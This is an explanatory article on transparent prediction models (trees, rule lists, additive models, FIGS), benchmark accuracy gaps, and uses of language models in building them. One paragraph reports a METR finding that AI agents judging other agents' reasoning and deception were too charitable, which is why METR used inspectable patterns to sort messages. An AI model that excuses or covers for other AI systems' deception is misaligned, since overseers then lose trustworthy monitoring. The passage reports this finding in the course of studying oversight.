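# Interpretable-by-design models built with the help of language models

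## Transparent models, opaque models and where a language model comes in

A transparent model is a prediction model whose whole computation a person can read and follow. Researchers also call such models interpretable by design, or glass-box models. Examples are short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and points scores. Criminologists were adding up points by hand in the 1920s. An opaque model, or black box, is too large or complex to follow step by step. The usual examples are neural networks and sums of hundreds of decision trees. Researchers have recently begun to improve transparent models with large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and able to follow written instructions. Language models are also opaque, so using them this way needs some care.

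Both kinds of model learn from labelled data, a table of past cases that each have some known facts (the features) and a known outcome (the label). A fitting procedure searches for a formula or set of rules that predicts the label from the features. The analyst fits the model on one part of the cases, the training set, and measures its accuracy on a separate part, the test set, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen by memorising them. For yes/no outcomes, a common measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For numerical outcomes, the measure is often R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting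 the average.

### Three models for one decision

Suppose a dental clinic wants to phone patients who are likely to miss an appointment. It knows each patient's age, how many appointments they missed in the past year, and the number of days between booking and appointment (the wait). It will phone anyone whose chance of missing is about 20 per cent or more. The numbers that follow are invented.

A decision tree sends each patient down a series of yes/no tests, called splits, to a leaf that holds the prediction:

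```
Missed any appointment in the past year?
  yes -> Wait longer than 14 days?
           yes -> 40% miss: phone
           no  -> 17% miss: do not phone
  no  -> Wait longer than 60 days?
           yes -> 24% miss: phone
           no  ->  6% miss: do not phone
```

In a rule list the order matters, and the first rule that fits the patient settles the matter:

```
IF      missed two or more appointments          THEN phone
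ELSE IF missed one AND wait longer than 14 days  THEN phone
ELSE IF wait longer than 60 days                 THEN phone
ELSE    do not phone
```

An additive model gives each feature its own separate contribution and adds them up:

| Feature | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| Starting value, every patient | −2.5 |
| Missed appointments | none 0; one +1.0; two or more +1.8 |
| Wait | up to 7 days 0; 8 to 30 days +0.5; over 30 days +1.0 |
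| Age | under 30 +0.4; 30 to 64 0; 65 and over −0.3 |

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total to a probability, so the clinic's 20 per cent threshold falls at a total of about −1.4. The general form of an additive model is g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is the starting value, and g is a fixed conversion such as the one from probability to total. Each f is a shape function, the curve that shows what one feature contributes. The shape function for the wait is flat except for steps after day 7 and day 30.

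For a 27-year-old patient who has never missed an appointment and has booked 40 days ahead, the tree puts the chance of a missed appointment at 6 per cent, and the rule list also ends in "do not phone". The additive model gives −2.5 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = −1.1, a chance of about 25 per cent, so the clinic phones. The disagreement comes from the 0.4 added for youth. Without it the total would be −1.5, just under the threshold for phoning, and neither the tree nor the list tests age. The tree also counts a wait of 20 days against a patient only if that patient has missed an appointment before, whereas the additive model adds the same 0.5 for everybody unless the analyst includes an extra term for the two features together. Reading a model in full means being able to compute its output for any patient from the page, see which facts play no part, and work out what change would alter the result.

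Real transparent models can be just as short. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a points score that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnoea. It gives 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for at least 40, and −6 for being female; a total above 1 is a positive screen. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 scores 2 and goes for a test. With normal blood pressure she would score −2. Such a score is an additive model with whole-number steps. Trees and rule lists are related too, since any tree becomes a rule list when each path from its top to a leaf is written out as a rule.

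Models become harder to read as they grow. The clinic's tree has three splits and fits on a card, but a tree with five hundred does not, and a sum of several hundred small trees is opaque even though each tree is easy to read. People therefore often count splits to estimate how hard a model is to read. This measure is rough because readers differ. Rudin and colleagues hold that each field has to set its own constraints on what counts as understandable, and *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that clinicians work from checklists, so even a readable tree may be awkward to use on a ward. A readable model can also be wrong, but being able to read it lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

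### Explaining an opaque model, or doing without one

Now suppose the clinic buys a neural network that outputs only a probability. An analyst can apply a separate method to the trained network to get a post-hoc explanation, such as a ranking of features by their influence on the output. The clinic then has to ask how well this explanation matches the network. This question doesn't arise with the additive model above, because the table that a reader inspects also computes the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use a transparent model for decisions with serious consequences wherever one is adequate.

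A surrogate is a post-hoc explanation that is easy to confuse with a transparent model because it has the same form. It is a small tree or linear formula that an analyst fits to imitate the network, using the network's outputs as labels instead of the clinic's records of who turned up. Analysts judge a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's, but they judge a transparent model that replaces the network by how accurately it predicts what patients did.

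Good fidelity does not guarantee good accuracy, or the reverse. If a network is right about 85 of 100 test patients and its surrogate gives the same yes/no answer for 90 of the 100, exactly one of the two models is right about each of the other ten. The surrogate's own accuracy could therefore be anything from 75 to 95 per cent. An analyst who wants to use a surrogate in place of the network, as some do after training a small model on a large one's outputs, has to test it again on real outcomes.

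COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret, and Rudin counts secret formulas as black boxes along with complicated ones. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race over and above age and criminal history. Rudin objects that such a surrogate model can reproduce the original's outputs well while using different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the surrogate's weight on race does not show whether COMPAS uses race at all.

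The replacement came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list. Its list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives, although COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors. The three rules were meant to replace COMPAS and don't show how it works, but a court that adopted them would not need to know.

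### Who developed the methods

The first decision-tree algorithm dates from 1963. CART, still the standard method for growing a single tree, dates from 1984. Much of the recent work comes from three groups. Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University develops algorithms, such as CORELS, that search for the best small model of a given form instead of building one greedily, a step at a time. Bin Yu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, improved the greedy approach, notably with FIGS, which grows several small trees and adds their outputs. Microsoft Research produced the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a modern additive model with accuracy comparable to that of large tree ensembles. Chandan Singh, one of Yu's co-authors on FIGS, is also the first author of several Microsoft Research papers that use language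 models in this work.

### Four places for a language model

In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) distinguish explaining a language model from using one to help people understand a dataset. Transparent modelling belongs to the second category. Language models of the size they discuss have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for a person to inspect, so every use of one puts an opaque step somewhere in the process. It matters to the reader of the finished model where that step falls and whether it is still there when the model makes a prediction. In the clinic example, suppose the receptionist also types a short note on every booking call.

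A language model can help fit a transparent model without being used at prediction time. If the clinic's tree has a split on the word "bus" in the notes, a language model can suggest related phrases such as "no car", "needs a lift" and "train strike", and the fitting procedure keeps those that improve the split on the training set. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, call a transparent model fitted with this kind of help an Aug-imodel. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write the rules themselves as short pieces of program code, one at a time, from samples of labelled cases. Everything that runs at prediction time is readable, but the language model's reasons for proposing a word or rule are not, so its proposals have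 to be tested against data.

Alternatively, the language model can take part in every prediction. For each new note, the clinic could ask it a question such as "Does the patient mention trouble getting here?" and feed the yes or no into the additive model as one more feature. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) predicted brain activity in people listening to stories from the answers to 29 such questions. Strictly speaking, a model like this is only partly transparent. Readers can see the questions and the weight on each answer, but not how the language model reaches a yes or a no, and a wrong answer enters the sum exactly as a right one would.

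The choice between these two arrangements matters in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns that sorted the messages, although the agents could have sorted the messages directly. Kumar and colleagues see good reason for this, because METR had also observed that AI agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. Patterns written with AI agents could share that bias, but people can inspect them.

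A language model can also help interpret a model that has already been fitted. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, converted the curves of additive models into text and gave them to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, one curve at a time. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, GPT-4 flagged as surprising that the predicted risk fell once creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rose above about 5. It suggested that there were too few such patients, or that very ill patients received more intensive care, and a clinician rated the comment accurate and potentially useful. The language model doesn't change the fitted model, which stays as readable as before. However, the process that produces the comments is opaque, even though they are written in plain language, and Bordt and colleagues treat them as hypotheses for experts to verify.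 *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) notes that the work on this tool did not test whether the surprising patterns hold in new patients.

Finally, a language model can describe patterns in raw data before anyone has fitted a model. Given the notes of patients who came and of patients who did not, it might propose that the absentees' notes mention shift work more often. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) automates this kind of search. From pairs such as "2 5" with "7" and "3 1" with "4", it generates candidate descriptions, scores each one by how well a language model predicts the outputs when given that description as its instruction, and varies the best until it arrives at something like "Add the inputs". The top description was correct 60 per cent of the time on synthetic mathematics datasets and 28 per cent on a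 collection of twenty language tasks. The description is a readable sentence, but the scoring is opaque because it runs through the language model. The method also cannot find the description of a task that the language model cannot perform. To get predictions from a description, somebody still has to turn it into a rule or have a language model apply it to every new case.

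## Choosing a model form and measuring the accuracy it gives up

Suppose the dental clinic's decision tree has an AUC of 0.72. That may be the best any model can do with age, past absences and waiting time, or the tree may miss a pattern that a stronger model would find. To check, the usual first step is to fit a strong opaque model as a reference, fit several transparent models to the same training cases, and compare them all on the same test cases. The gap is the reference's accuracy minus the transparent model's. If the reference also gets 0.72, the clinic gives up no accuracy by using the tree. If it gets 0.80, the clinic can try other transparent forms or collect better features before deciding whether the remaining loss matters.

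*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then moving to additive models and more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. It cites a much older comparison in which simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Fitting a complex reference model first produces the same table of scores, but it lets the analyst see earlier when further work on the transparent models would add little accuracy.

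The accuracy gap is only informative if the reference model is good. A common choice is gradient boosting, which adds up many trees and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular implementations, and their settings matter a great deal. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) ran five methods at their default settings. On a credit-fraud dataset of 284,807 cases, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.685, while logistic regression, an additive model with one fixed weight per feature, had 0.979. An analyst who used that LightGBM model as the reference would have concluded that transparency greatly improved accuracy. It is safer to tune the reference by trying many settings and keeping the one that does best on a validation set, which is data held back from fitting. The transparent models need the same tuning, or the comparison will favor the reference.

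### Fitting the candidates with imodels and InterpretML

Two open Python packages cover most of the transparent models in this field. Both follow the interface of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, in which every model has a `fit` command that learns from labelled cases and a `predict` command that applies the result to new ones. An analyst can therefore swap one model for another by changing a single line. For the clinic, with the patients' features in `X` and the outcomes in `y`, the whole first comparison might look like this:

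```python
from imodels import GreedyTreeClassifier, FIGSClassifier
from interpret.glassbox import ExplainableBoostingClassifier
from sklearn.ensemble import HistGradientBoostingClassifier
from sklearn.model_selection import RepeatedStratifiedKFold, cross_val_score

splits = RepeatedStratifiedKFold(n_splits=5, n_repeats=4, random_state=0)
models = {
    "reference":      HistGradientBoostingClassifier(),
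    "single tree":    GreedyTreeClassifier(max_leaf_nodes=8),
    "sum of trees":   FIGSClassifier(max_rules=8),
    "additive model": ExplainableBoostingClassifier(),
}
auc = {name: cross_val_score(m, X, y, cv=splits, scoring="roc_auc")
       for name, m in models.items()}
gap = {name: auc["reference"] - auc[name] for name in models}
```

For each of four different shufflings, the code cuts the data into five parts and uses each part once as the test set while fitting on the other four. Every model gets an AUC on each of the same twenty splits, so the analyst can subtract one model's AUC from another's on each split. A serious comparison would also tune every model within each training set.

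The first package, imodels, came from Yu's group at Berkeley. Singh, Nasseri and colleagues (2021) sorted its models into four forms: trees, rule lists, short formulas such as points scores, and rule sets, in which each rule acts independently of the others. Its current list has more than twenty entries, including CART, FIGS, hierarchical shrinkage, Bayesian rule lists and several additive models. The package can print the rules of any rule-based model as a table with one row per rule. It also has a wrapper that trains an opaque model and fits a surrogate to it. The rule lists handle only yes/no outcomes, and the documentation warns that one of the Bayesian methods fails on large problems.

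Like CORELS, some newer methods search for the best small model. FastSmallTree finds the tree with the lowest total of error plus a penalty per leaf, and proves that no other tree on the same yes/no features has a lower total. FastRiskScore looks for a points score with a limited number of conditions. In the developers' own tests on small problems where they could check the answer, it found the best possible score in 49 of 50 cases, against 28 for FasterRisk, the earlier method it started from. The developers credit both methods to an "autoresearch loop", a term that usually means AI agents repeatedly editing code and keeping the changes that score better.

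Microsoft's InterpretML package offers "glassbox" models, which include linear models, rule lists and the EBM, and "blackbox" methods, which produce post-hoc explanations of any model. A dashboard shows both kinds side by side. People install the package mainly for its EBM implementation, which was the first.

Both packages were in use in 2026, but there is better evidence of upkeep for imodels. Its developers tested the new solvers in version 3.0.4 on datasets from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for prediction from tables, so they were still adding methods at least four years after the first paper. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues chose InterpretML's EBM for a large comparison in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), partly because they considered the implementation mature and well documented. Neither fact shows how quickly the maintainers fix bugs, so a team that plans to rely on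 a package for years should look at its recent releases first.

### How large the gap is on benchmark data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They fitted models 68,500 times, including the search for good settings, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for such data. Transparent models are therefore not always less accurate, but additive models could still fall a few points short on a particular dataset. The result may not apply to simpler forms such as a five-line rule list, which is usually less flexible than an additive model.

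Billa and colleagues cover many more forms and datasets, but they compare only transparent models. Their results therefore show which transparent models to try, but not how much accuracy is lost by using one. They took 137 regression datasets (numerical outcomes) and 79 yes/no classification datasets from a public collection, after discarding synthetic ones whose exact formulas might favour particular methods. Their "sixteen methods" are nine for regression and seven for classification, with four used for both. They fitted each model on half the data, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter, rotating the parts four times. They capped ordinary decision trees at six levels to keep them readable.

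On regression tasks, the EBM had the best average rank, followed by a group of symbolic regression, IGANN and polynomial regression. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula, and IGANN is an additive model whose shape functions come from small neural networks. Single trees, nearest-neighbour prediction and plain linear models came last. A direct comparison of scores found no significant difference between the EBM and symbolic regression. Dataset characteristics predicted much of how the methods compared. Linear models did badly where the relationship was far from a straight line, and all the methods tended to score similarly where one feature tracked the outcome closely.

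For classification, the ranking mostly disappeared. Billa and colleagues scored these models by F1, which combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The EBM had a slight advantage, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worse. The rest overlapped too heavily to rank, even when the datasets were sorted by size, balance or difficulty. The Brier score, which measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are, gave no ranking either. An analyst therefore can't pick the best transparent classifier from a description of the data and has to fit several.

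GOSDT, which searches for a provably optimal small tree, produced much smaller, more readable trees than the ordinary greedy method but took about a hundred times as long. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate. The extra time hardly matters for a clinic that refits a model once a year, and the newer solvers in imodels aim to reduce it.

### Rudin's claim and tabular foundation models

Rudin and colleagues claimed in 2021 that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data, and that interpretable models are not generally less accurate than black boxes. Part of their argument is that benchmarks fix the dataset and the measure of success, whereas in a real project an analyst who can see what a model is doing may find errors in the data, correct them and refit the model. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage of interpretable models. However, the models used for comparison have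 also changed since 2021.

Developers have recently begun training neural networks in advance on a very large number of tables. Given labelled cases and new ones, these tabular foundation models predict the missing labels directly, without a separate round of fitting. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, describes a model for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features. Prior Labs claims that it clearly beats tuned tree-based models on the TabArena benchmark and matches a complex combination of models that takes four hours to tune.

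TabArena makes it possible to check such claims against a transparent model. As *Position* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 51 hand-picked datasets and repeats its splits to reduce the effect of chance. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, so that a method rises by beating others on many datasets. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage of a method's error that the best method on the same dataset would remove, averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another foundation model, prints the full leaderboard of 99 entries, from which these five come:

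| Method | Elo | Improvability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default settings | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

A random forest is an average of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. For example, suppose the best method on a yes/no task has an AUC of 0.90, which is 0.10 short of perfect. Applying the average percentages to that task gives TabPFN-3.5 an AUC of about 0.892, XGBoost 0.878, the EBM 0.873 and the linear model 0.847. Results on individual datasets will vary around these figures.

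On this evidence, Rudin and colleagues were roughly right about the opaque models of their time. In the example, the EBM trails tuned XGBoost by about half a point of AUC and is ahead of the random forest. The difference from XGBoost is probably real, since the margins of error on the two Elo ratings do not overlap, but it would change few decisions. The EBM trails the foundation models by about four times as much, and the claim that most algorithms perform similarly no longer holds. The leaderboard also includes no small decision trees or rule lists. The EBM is among its most accurate transparent entries, and a model small enough to fit on a card might do considerably worse.

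The measured gap depends heavily on how recent the reference model is. The first edition of *TabArena* gave tuned XGBoost an improvability of 9.4 per cent. By late 2026 the figure had nearly doubled, mostly because competing methods had improved. Some of the increase may come from the larger number of entries, since the best of 99 methods on a dataset is partly best by luck. TabPFN-2.5 led when its developers announced it in November 2025, but a year later its best version ranked fifteenth. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranks LimiX-2-1016 first among 109 entries. An analyst doesn't need the current leader, but a reference that is several years old can make the gap look smaller than it is. The reference is never used on patients, so it can be a model the clinic couldn't run every day.

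The accuracy gap also depends on how much readability the analyst requires. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, searched for versions of XGBoost that use few features, let few features interact, and contain few effects that both rise and fall. On twenty yes/no tasks, their best models had AUCs similar to XGBoost tuned for accuracy alone, while using fewer features and interactions. Even with these limits, a sum of many trees is hard to follow step by step. Still, the result suggests that some of an opaque model's complexity adds little accuracy, and that plotting accuracy against size for several versions of a model is more useful than comparing only two.

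### Turning a gap into decisions

A difference in AUC shows little about what will happen to patients. To find out, the analyst has to fix the threshold at which the model triggers an action and count the actions. The analyst can then measure sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

In an invented example, an emergency department compares an opaque model with a transparent one for deciding which patients need a scan. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 have the injury the scan is meant to find. The staff set each model's threshold so that it catches 19 of the 20, a sensitivity of 0.95. At those thresholds, the opaque model has a specificity of 0.50 and the transparent model 0.45.

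| Per 1,000 patients | Opaque model | Transparent model |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patients scanned | 19 | 19 |
| Injured patients missed | 1 | 1 |
| Uninjured patients scanned | 490 | 539 |
| Uninjured patients cleared | 490 | 441 |

The transparent model's specificity is five points lower, which means 49 more needless scans per 1,000 patients (5 per cent of the 980 who are uninjured). The department can weigh the radiation, expense and waiting time of those scans against any benefit of having a model that doctors can check. The lower specificity would matter much less if a false positive led only to a phone call from a dental receptionist.

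The accuracy gap between two models can depend on the threshold. Models with equal AUCs may differ in specificity at a sensitivity of 0.95, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. The rate of missed cases is also hard to estimate when few patients are injured. If a test set of 1,000 patients includes 20 injured ones and a model catches 19, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Two models that seem equally sensitive on so few cases could differ in true sensitivity by an amount that matters far more than 49 scans.

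### What to look at before choosing

The first consideration is sample size. With few cases, a flexible model can fit noise, and a simpler one may match or beat it. On Nori and colleagues' heart-disease dataset of only 303 patients, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.895 and XGBoost with default settings reached 0.87. In the regression datasets of Billa and colleagues, symbolic regression did especially well on small samples and relatively worse on larger ones, apparently because favoring short formulas kept it from using the extra data. Missing values can shrink a sample further. Most of the transparent methods in that study could not handle them, so the researchers deleted the affected columns and rows.

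The number of features affects both accuracy and readability. A higher ratio of features to cases was associated with lower scores for EBMs, trees and especially nearest-neighbour models, while linear models and symbolic regression held up better. An EBM, in the form that Schneider and colleagues tested, also gives every feature a curve. Each curve is easy to read, but few people will read all 200 in a model with 200 features. Dropping features first and measuring how much accuracy is lost is often better.

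An additive model needs pair terms to capture interactions, such as the one between waiting time and past absences in the clinic's tree. Fitting an EBM with and without pair terms is a quick way to test whether interactions matter, since they do if the pairs clearly improve accuracy. Leaving the pairs out can also distort comparisons between models. An earlier study found IGANN more accurate than the EBM, but Billa and colleagues got a different result, which they attribute to the earlier study having switched off the EBM's pair terms. If the reference model is still much more accurate when the pairs are on, the remaining pattern may involve three or more features at once, and a small tree or a sum of trees is worth trying.

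Both packages expect a table of columns, so free text needs separate handling. An analyst can turn notes into columns by counting words, but this loses much of their meaning, and the accuracy gap is usually wider on text than on tables. Language models are most useful here, and several methods described later are designed to narrow the gap. When a table mixes numbers with a notes field, it helps to fit the reference model with and without the notes before building features from them, to see whether they improve accuracy.

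The measured difference between two models also varies from one data split to another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that over the clinic's twenty splits the reference beats the EBM by 0.008 on average, but the difference ranges from −0.015 to +0.030 and the EBM scores higher on seven splits. The clinic then has no good evidence that the reference is better. The splits reuse the same patients, so they are not twenty separate experiments, and the real uncertainty is larger than their spread suggests. Picking the best of ten transparent models by test score also makes the winner look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. To avoid this bias, the clinic can choose a model on one part of the data and report its accuracy on another part that played no role in the choice. If the differences between several transparent models are within the noise, the clinic can pick the one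 that its receptionists find easiest to use.

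## Growing a small sum of decision trees

The form that the clinic's receptionists find easiest to use may well be a single small tree, and CART is the usual way to grow one. CART starts with all the training cases in one group, called a node, and tries every yes/no test on every feature. For each test it calculates the impurity decrease. This is the amount by which the split reduces the squared error that remains when the tree predicts the average outcome of each group:

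```
decrease = SS(node) − SS(left) − SS(right)
SS(A)    = sum of (yᵢ − ȳ_A)² over the cases i in group A
```

Here yᵢ is the outcome of case i and ȳ_A is the average outcome in group A. CART makes the split with the largest decrease, then repeats this in each of the two new groups. It is greedy because it never revises a split. For yes/no outcomes it normally uses Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" cases in the group. If the analyst codes yes as 1 and no as 0, the squared error of a group is its size times p(1 − p), so the two measures choose the same split.

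### Why one tree needs copies of itself

This example has eight invented patients, one for each combination of three yes/no facts: an earlier missed appointment (x1), a wait of more than 30 days (x2) and an age under 30 (x3). Over the next year each patient misses y = x1 + x2·x3 appointments. An earlier missed appointment adds one, and a wait of more than 30 days adds another only if the patient is under 30.

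CART splits on x1 first, which separates patients with outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 1 from patients with outcomes 1, 1, 1 and 2. The effect of a long wait on young patients is the same on both sides, but a single tree has to test x2 and x3 separately under x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, so it needs five splits. If the analyst allows only three, CART fits one half of the patients exactly and predicts the average for the other half.

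The copying grows quickly as trees are added to the sum. To reproduce a sum of independent trees, a single tree generally needs at least as many leaves as the product of their leaf counts. Five trees with three leaves each have ten splits in total, but the single tree that matches them has 243 leaves. In *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out two problems besides the loss of readability. A deep tree makes many more splits, so it is more likely to split on a feature that is only noise. Each of its leaves also holds fewer cases, so its predictions vary more from one sample to another.

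### How FIGS chooses between growing a tree and starting one

FIGS keeps CART's formula but applies it to several trees at once.

1. The analyst sets a cap on the total number of splits. The model starts with no trees.
2. FIGS subtracts the model's current prediction from each case's outcome. The remainder is the residual, the part of the outcome that the model has not yet accounted for. In the first round the residuals are the outcomes themselves.
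3. For every leaf of every existing tree, FIGS finds the split with the largest impurity decrease, with residuals in place of outcomes. It does the same for an empty new tree, whose only node holds all the cases.
4. FIGS makes the single best of these splits. Either an existing tree grows or the sum gains a new tree.
5. Each new leaf gets the average residual of its cases plus the value of the node that FIGS has just split. The top node of a new tree has the value 0.
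6. FIGS returns to step 2 until it reaches the cap.

To make a prediction, the model runs the case down every tree and adds up the leaf values.

For the eight patients, the squared error around the overall average of 0.75 is 3.5. Three rounds remove all of it:

| Round | Best split in an existing tree | Best split for a new tree | Error left after the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x1: 2.0 | 1.5 |
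| 2 | x2, among patients with x1 = 0: 0.25 | x2: 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | x3, among patients with x2 = 1: 1.0 | x3: 0.5 | 0 |

In the second round, a new tree gains twice as much as extending the existing one because it can use all eight patients, whereas each leaf of the x1 tree holds only four. (A split on x3 would have scored the same as x2, and the choice between them is arbitrary.) In the third round it pays to extend the new tree. The finished model has three splits and fits every patient exactly:

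```
Missed an appointment before?      Wait longer than 30 days?
  yes -> 1.25                        yes -> Under 30?
  no  -> 0.25                                 yes ->  0.75

no  -> -0.25
                                     no  -> -0.25
```

The model predicts 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 missed appointments for a 27-year-old with an earlier absence and a wait of 40 days. A reader has to follow a path through each tree and add the two results, whereas a reader of the single tree follows only one path. A count of splits does not capture this extra work. For yes/no outcomes, the total can also fall below 0 or above 1.

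Other methods also add up trees but build them differently. A random forest grows each tree independently. Gradient boosting never returns to an earlier tree, so in round ten it cannot add a split to the tree from round two. Backfitting, an older procedure for additive models, revisits its components in a fixed cycle, but the analyst has to decide beforehand how many there are and which features each may use. FIGS compares possible splits across all its trees before making each one, and the fitting process determines the number of trees.

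Analysts can set the cap using cross-validation, with the same rotation of held-out parts as in the clinic's first comparison, and their judgement of how large a model people will read. In the code for that comparison, `max_rules=8` sets this cap. Tan and colleagues warn that cross-validation alone tends to lead to larger models. Analysts can also stop adding splits when no remaining split reduces the error by more than a set amount.

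FIGS is slower than CART. With n cases, d features and m splits, its worst-case run time grows as d·m²·n², against d·m·n² for CART. The extra factor of m arises because each split in FIGS changes the residuals of cases in all the other trees, so FIGS has to search their leaves again, whereas a split in CART doesn't affect other leaves. The difference is small in practice if m is 10 or 15.

CART's leaf values are always the best possible for its tree, but in FIGS the trees overlap, so a later tree can make an earlier tree's values slightly wrong. The analyst can correct this at the end by cycling through the finished trees and refitting their values. Tan and colleagues found that this usually changed little in their simulations and left it optional.

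### Results on benchmark data

Tan and colleagues compared FIGS with other small models on fifteen datasets. Six have yes/no outcomes and between 768 and 101,763 cases. The other nine have numerical outcomes and between 200 and 116,640 cases, and three of them come from formulas that the statistician Jerome Friedman devised for simulations. The team fitted and tuned the models on 80 per cent of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for six random divisions. They plotted test accuracy against the number of splits, so readers can compare the methods at whatever size they find acceptable.

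The baselines on every dataset were CART, RuleFit and boosted stumps (one-split trees that gradient boosting adds together). The team added C4.5, another greedy tree method, for datasets with yes/no outcomes, and a version of CART that minimises absolute instead of squared error for those with numerical outcomes. A random forest of 100 trees was the opaque model used for comparison.

On average, FIGS was the most accurate of the small models with very few splits, and its lead was larger on datasets with more cases. With fewer than 15 splits, it also beat the random forest on two of the larger datasets, Credit (30,000 cases) and Recidivism (6,172). On Diabetes, the smallest yes/no dataset (768 cases), FIGS did very well with fewer than 10 splits, but further splits fitted noise and lowered its test accuracy. A clinic with a few hundred records should therefore keep the cap on splits low.

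The 2025 PNAS version of *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* calls this performance state-of-the-art in its abstract. That description is fair for small rule-based models of the kinds tested. The results are weaker evidence about the gap to the best opaque models, because a random forest is no longer a strong baseline, as the TabArena leaderboard showed. The comparison favored RuleFit in one respect by counting each of its terms as one split, even though a term can combine several tests. It included no optimal trees because GOSDT could not handle datasets of this size.

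Tan and colleagues also checked whether FIGS avoids copying. They counted a split as repeated if the same model had another split on the same feature with a threshold within 0.01. FIGS had a smaller share of repeated splits than CART on all the datasets they studied.

Simulated data show more directly which patterns suit which method, because the true formula is known. The simulations used 50 features, up to 2,500 cases and four formulas: a plain sum of 20 features, a single condition on eight features at once, and two sums of five separate three-way interactions. An additive model with smooth curves was best on the plain sum and poor on the other three. Random forests and XGBoost handled the interactions but fitted the plain sum badly. FIGS was the best method or close to it on all four once the sample reached a moderate size, so an analyst who doesn't know which kind of pattern the data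 contain has some reason to try it early.

### What the theory proves

Three members of the same team had shown earlier that single trees are inefficient on additive data no matter how the analyst grows them. If the true outcome is a sum of smooth effects of d features, the squared error of any single tree shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of cases. With ten features the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many cases.

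Tan and colleagues prove a better rate for sums of trees. They assume that the features fall into K statistically independent blocks and that the outcome is a sum of one smooth function per block. Some sum of trees then has an error of order at most K·n^(−2/(b+2)), where b is the number of features in the largest block. If each of the ten features is its own block, the exponent is −2/3, and halving the error takes only about 2.8 times as many cases. If all the features belong to one block, the rate is the same as for a single tree.

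The proof's weakness is that it assumes an oracle that supplies the right tree structures. It does not show that FIGS, or any other practical method, would find them.

The other theorem is about FIGS itself. Under the same assumptions about the data, if FIGS had unlimited cases and could calculate every impurity decrease exactly, each of its trees would use features from only one block. Tan and colleagues call this disentanglement. In the example with eight patients, the three facts are independent, and FIGS gave x1 one tree and the pair x2 and x3 another. Real samples are finite, and real features are rarely independent. In the clinic's records, age and past absences probably go together, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Together, the two results offer a plausible explanation of why FIGS does well, but neither guarantees its accuracy on an actual dataset.

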